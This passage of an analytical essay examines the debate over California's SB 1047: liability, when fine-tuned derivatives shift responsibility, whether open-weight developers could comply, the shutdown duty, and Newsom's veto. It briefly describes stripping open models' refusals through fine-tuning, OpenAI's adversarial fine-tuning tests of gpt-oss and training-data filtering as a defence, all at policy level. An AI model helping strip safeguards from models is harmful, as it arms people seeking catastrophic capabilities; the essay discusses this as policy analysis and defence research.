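Ball replied that the law on software was much less settled than the bill's supporters claimed. Cyberattacks cause billions of dollars of damage every year, yet software makers rarely pay for it. Courts might treat AI models with the same leniency, and SB 1047 would have ended that possibility. This is the best support for Howard's comparison in the debate, because the makers of word processors and browsers also owe reasonable care in principle but seldom face a successful negligence claim.

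Calvin agreed that such cases had rarely succeeded, partly because it is hard to prove what caused the harm and that the developer could have foreseen it. But he rejected the common explanation that software licences protect developers by making users waive their right to sue, since a bank that loses money to hackers never agreed to the licence of the model they used. He also expected courts to become less lenient after a real disaster. He said massive liability for drug makers over misuse of their products had seemed a novel idea until the opioid lawsuits against Purdue Pharma.

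Ball worried most about an ambitious prosecutor. After a cyberattack, investigators might learn that the attackers had used a certain model but not what they had asked it. A single judge might then have to decide whether the model had "materially enabled" the attack, and could set a poor standard for the whole country. Calvin answered that important negligence rules have always come from individual cases like this. He was right, but the uncertainty would have remained, and the bill would have given a state official a new reason to bring the first case.

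Calvin also mentioned Howard by name, though not in connection with liability. He credited Howard with taking AI risk seriously and believing that open source was the best defence against it, but doubted that open source would work against something like a biological weapon. He said he had some sympathy for holding only users responsible for misuse of email or social media, but thought there was a real chance that advanced AI would be too dangerous for that approach. The strength of Howard's comparison therefore depends partly on how capable models will become, which neither side could settle in 2024.

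### Penalties in the laws that followed

Most of this dispute does not apply to SB 53, which California enacted in 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally. It does not contain SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

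The enacted law also has smaller penalties, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded amendments that lowered the maximum from $10 million. Another amendment exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith, if they were reasonable under the circumstances. This is a limited version of the protection Mowshowitz had thought SB 1047 offered.

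New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Its fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving even the cheapest covered model could have cost the developer $10 million.

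## Who would have been responsible for a modified model, and could open models comply?

Under SB 1047, the company that trained a covered model would have stayed responsible for modified copies of it, unless someone else did a very large amount of further training on them. A company that published its model's weights could have complied as long as the model stayed safe when outsiders modified it cheaply. Howard was right that the company would have had few options if the model failed that test. Mowshowitz largely agreed, but thought nobody should publish such a model.

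### Who answers for a modified copy?

The April text defined a "derivative model" as any copy of another model, modified or not, or a combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition. The original model's developer had nearly all the duties, including taking reasonable precautions against someone using a derivative to cause a catastrophe. These precautions had to cover dangers that would appear only after fine-tuning, which, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted, counted among the original model's hazardous capabilities.

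This rule protected people who built on open models, but it set no limit on how much training they could add. In May, Mowshowitz imagined a company, Acme, that takes the largest Llama 3 and trains it with another 10^27 operations, ten times the bill's threshold. Acme's model would be far more capable than Meta's, yet it would still count as a derivative, so any responsibility for it would fall on Meta. Mowshowitz doubted that a court would accept this result, but he called the rule a loophole and wanted the legislature to close it. He credited the point to Quintin Pope and other critics, not to Howard.

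He proposed that the new developer should become responsible once the added training passed 25% of the original compute, or 10^26 operations if that was lower. The exact percentage mattered less to him than the principle that whoever did most of the work should answer for the result. Another critic, Nick Moran, compared the derivative rule to a ban on selling blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in one. Mowshowitz replied that writing a book takes far more effort than making the blank pages, whereas if a small amount of fine-tuning turns a model into a guide to chemical weapons, the original developer has done most of the work.

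In early June Wiener announced a 25% rule. The amended bill also required developers who let others fine-tune their models to supply the information needed to work out whether the fine-tuning had exceeded the limit. Two weeks later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the percentage with a fixed number of operations. The August amendments kept that number and added a minimum cost of $10 million. Mowshowitz explained in his guide to the final bill that a fine-tuned model had to exceed both limits.

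| Version | Further training that shifted responsibility | Original trained with 10^26 operations | Original trained with 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| April text | No amount | None | None |
| Mowshowitz's proposal, May | 25% of the original compute or 10^26 operations, whichever is lower | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Early June text | More than 25% of the original compute | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
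| Committee text, 18 June | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Final text, August | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |

The fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations made little difference for a model that only just met the bill's threshold. For a model ten times larger, it cut the limit from 25% of the original compute to 3%, which relieved the original developer of responsibility much sooner. The $10 million condition would have had no effect at first. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so prices would have had to fall by two thirds before the condition mattered.

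The final definition of a derivative appears to contain a mistake. Under the bill that the California Legislature passed, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used at most 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1,000. The drafters almost certainly meant the opposite, because the original developer was supposed to be responsible for cheap changes. The bill also required a developer's safety plan to assess the risks of later modification, including fine-tuning, whatever the modification cost.

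### Howard's example: Qwen 2

In his June article, Howard objected that even the 25% rule left developers responsible for changes they could not control. His example was Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The chat version's answers followed the Chinese government's line that Taiwan had never been a country and that reports of detention camps for Uyghurs were a lie. Other developers used about 0.03% of the original training time to make a variant called Dolphin. Its answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status and stated that China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities. The bill's limit was roughly 800 times what Dolphin had needed, so Howard concluded that Alibaba would have been responsible for Dolphin's answers.

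In fact the bill would not have applied to either model. Alibaba reported training Qwen 2 72B on about 7 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 72 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 operations

That is 3% of the threshold for a covered model, and the bill creates no duties for derivatives of a model that is not covered. A changed answer about Taiwan is also nothing like a critical harm.

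The example is also weaker evidence about safeguards than it first appears, because Dolphin's developers started from Qwen 2's base model, as Howard mentions later in the article. They never used the chat version, so they did not remove the political training Alibaba had given it. The base model had probably already learned the facts about Xinjiang from its training text, so fine-tuning did more to change its answers than to teach it new facts.

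This difference matters under the bill because, before release, a developer can look for dangerous knowledge that a model already contains, but has to predict what dangerous knowledge strangers will add later if a little fine-tuning is enough to add it.

Howard's broader point still holds, because anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing requests. Mowshowitz said the same in May. He expected a malicious user to start by removing an open model's safety training, and he told developers who were relying on refusals to "find a new plan".

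### The committee's doubt

The committee's staff had a similar worry about the limit in their own amendments. It would have made the original developer responsible for any fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the compute used to train a model at the threshold, and the staff wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible."

They cited leaked specifications, which they warned might be unreliable, indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI told its customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training.

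The comparison shows that a little training can change a model, but not how much training would make one dangerous. A hundred examples can change a chatbot's tone or the format of its answers without teaching it to design a pathogen. The staff acknowledged that they did not know how much training was dangerous, and they let a state agency revise the limit from 2027 as evidence came in.

If the limit had been much lower, such as 200,000 tokens, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on all of its developer's duties. Mowshowitz argued against setting the limit too low, which would excuse Meta, or too high, which would let other companies build on Meta's model and blame Meta for the result. Some critics feared that the limit would be lowered to zero, but he thought the courts would reject any attempt to do so. The $10 million minimum settled that question in August because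 the agency could not change it.

### Could open developers comply?

In his open letter of May, Wiener assured open-source developers that almost all of them would face "literally no requirements at all", and that the few who trained models more powerful than any yet released could comply. They would have to test for a handful of extremely dangerous capabilities and, if they found one, install reasonable safeguards.

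Howard replied that a developer can build safeguards into a system but not into a model. A company that runs a chatbot can check users' prompts and the model's answers, have a person review difficult cases, and cut off abusive users. It can do none of this if it releases the weights, because the recipient runs the model and can retrain it. He therefore thought the bill could block every open model above the threshold. Wiener's first assurance would then do little for small developers, because even with no duties of their own, they would have to pay a commercial provider for the best models.

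Howard's conclusion goes further than his argument. In his letter, Wiener asked for safeguards only if testing found a dangerous capability. A developer whose model could not help anyone cause a catastrophe, even after fine-tuning, could have published it without safeguards. Howard's reasoning applies to models that do have such a capability, and Mowshowitz conceded most of it for those models. In May, he listed as a possible downside that the bill might eventually cap the capabilities of open-weight models at some unknown level above GPT-4, while closed models with better protections went further.

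The final bill kept this difference between open and closed models. It required developers to protect their models against theft and unsafe modification, but this duty covered only the derivatives they controlled. The duty to take reasonable care over safeguards extended to derivatives in general, so a developer planning to publish a model's weights would have had to consider what strangers might do with them.

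### Later evidence on open-weight models

In 2024, neither side had much evidence about whether a developer can foresee or limit harmful modification. Two studies from 2025 are relevant to this question.

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. They fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at hazardous biology and hacking, then compared it with OpenAI's closed models and other companies' open models. The modified model stayed below the level OpenAI classes as high risk and added little to what existing open models could already do. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to publish the weights.

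This is close to the assessment that SB 1047 would have required, so at least one wealthy company could carry it out. That is evidence against Howard's claim that nobody can reasonably vouch for a model outside a system. But OpenAI could test only the modification methods its researchers knew, and it cannot withdraw the weights if someone finds a better one. The result was reassuring partly because gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best closed model, and it doesn't show how to publish a model that fails the test.

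In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to build protection into a model's weights. They filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained language models from scratch, so the models never learned the material. They then fine-tuned the models on such text to see how quickly they would learn it. The filtered models resisted this for much longer than models that had received safety training only at the end, and did about as well on unrelated tasks.

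Howard had written that developers cannot install safeguards in a model, and this work suggests that they can, at least partially. But filtering has serious limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or lets it look up. The models were small, and the fine-tuning they resisted used a tiny fraction of the 3 × 10^25 operations up to which SB 1047 would have held the original developer responsible. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because hacking skills overlap with ordinary programming.

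### The shutdown duty

The bill also required developers to be able to shut down a covered model. This would have ruled out open release if it had applied to every copy, but it never clearly did. The April text covered copies on computers within someone's "custody, control, or possession", which Mowshowitz read as leaving out copies that other people had downloaded. The early June text was meant to make this exception clearer, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was hard to interpret.

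The committee then limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the duty no longer covered downloaded copies, modified or not. The staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch. The final text applied the same limit to the covered model itself.

Howard also objected that the shutdown requirement began before training. He argued that a half-trained model is only a list of numbers and needs no off switch unless someone connects it to other systems, which he would count as deployment. He may be right that most training runs are harmless, but open developers could have met the requirement easily, because they would only have needed to be able to stop their own computers.

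The exception addressed open developers' practical objection but partly undermined the bill's purpose, which is why Mowshowitz disliked it. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, nobody could shut down all the copies, and the law would not have required anyone to try.

### Regulating release or deployment

Howard proposed regulating systems instead of models. A system would be covered if the total compute used to make its models, including any fine-tuning and merging, exceeded the threshold. Whoever ran the system would have to test it, and publishing weights would carry no duties. He thought this law would be easier to enforce, because theft, illegal profiling and making drugs are already crimes whether or not the offender uses AI. He also wanted to keep weights available because outside researchers need them to study how models behave and to design safe systems.

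Howard did not discuss how his proposal would affect people who use open models. A startup that ran someone else's covered model had no duties as a developer under SB 1047, but under his proposal it would be running a covered system and would have to do the safety testing itself. The change would free Meta from the bill when it published a model and shift the burden to Meta's users, many of them the small developers he wanted to protect.

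Mowshowitz mainly objected that rules about use come too late. He made this argument in May in direct reply to Howard's first submission, and more generally after the veto in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. There he wrote that a sufficiently capable model can quickly be put to any purpose, and that a ban on certain uses would not deter terrorists, hackers or hostile governments that already have the weights. He considered the ability to cause a catastrophe a property of the model, and concluded that only its developer could prevent one without massive intrusion into everyone else's lives.

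Howard said that models are neither safe nor unsafe, and compared them to the printing press, encryption, and pen and paper. His position and the supporters' are less opposed than they sound. Weights on a disk harm nobody, as Howard said, but publishing them may still be the last step at which anyone can prevent a particular harm.

Howard came close to admitting this. He wrote on 17 June that another developer could always remove the safeguards from an open system, and that his kind of regulation "can't actually control what people do". Two days later he conceded more plainly that open release would put powerful models in the hands of more people with good intentions and more with bad ones, but he thought that effectively banning it would leave direct access only to employees of large technology companies. His proposal is therefore a reasonable way to reduce accidents, but it does not achieve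 SB 1047's main aim, which was to stop someone from deliberately using a model to cause a catastrophe.

### Newsom's veto message

Some of the reasons Newsom gave for his veto resemble Howard's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Howard had asked in April for rules on risky uses instead of development. Newsom also argued that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. Howard had made a similar point in June, citing Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which a simple algorithm wrongly cut people's welfare payments.

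The resemblance does not go much further. Newsom did not mention Howard or open source, or discuss published weights or fine-tuning. He worried that a law limited to the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, while Howard most feared that the law would cover open models at all. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Many other opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had called for rules on use, and nothing in the message shows where Newsom got the idea.

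Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. Newsom had earlier warned that the bill might have a chilling effect, and Mowshowitz thought he would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. Mowshowitz suspected that the real reasons were industry lobbying, concern about innovation or Newsom's presidential ambitions, but offered no direct evidence for any of them. He had better grounds for rejecting Newsom's claim that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill required a developer to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, and did not regulate each task that people gave it.

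Mowshowitz also warned open-source developers who welcomed the veto that rules on use could hurt them more than SB 1047 would have. He expected a growing list of things that anyone deploying an AI would have to ensure or prevent, and he doubted that legislators would exempt open models once people used them to break those rules. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, shared this fear. He pointed out that Newsom had already ordered would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

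Newsom announced that three academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help California develop "responsible guardrails" for deploying generative AI. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, places its main duties on the developers of large models.
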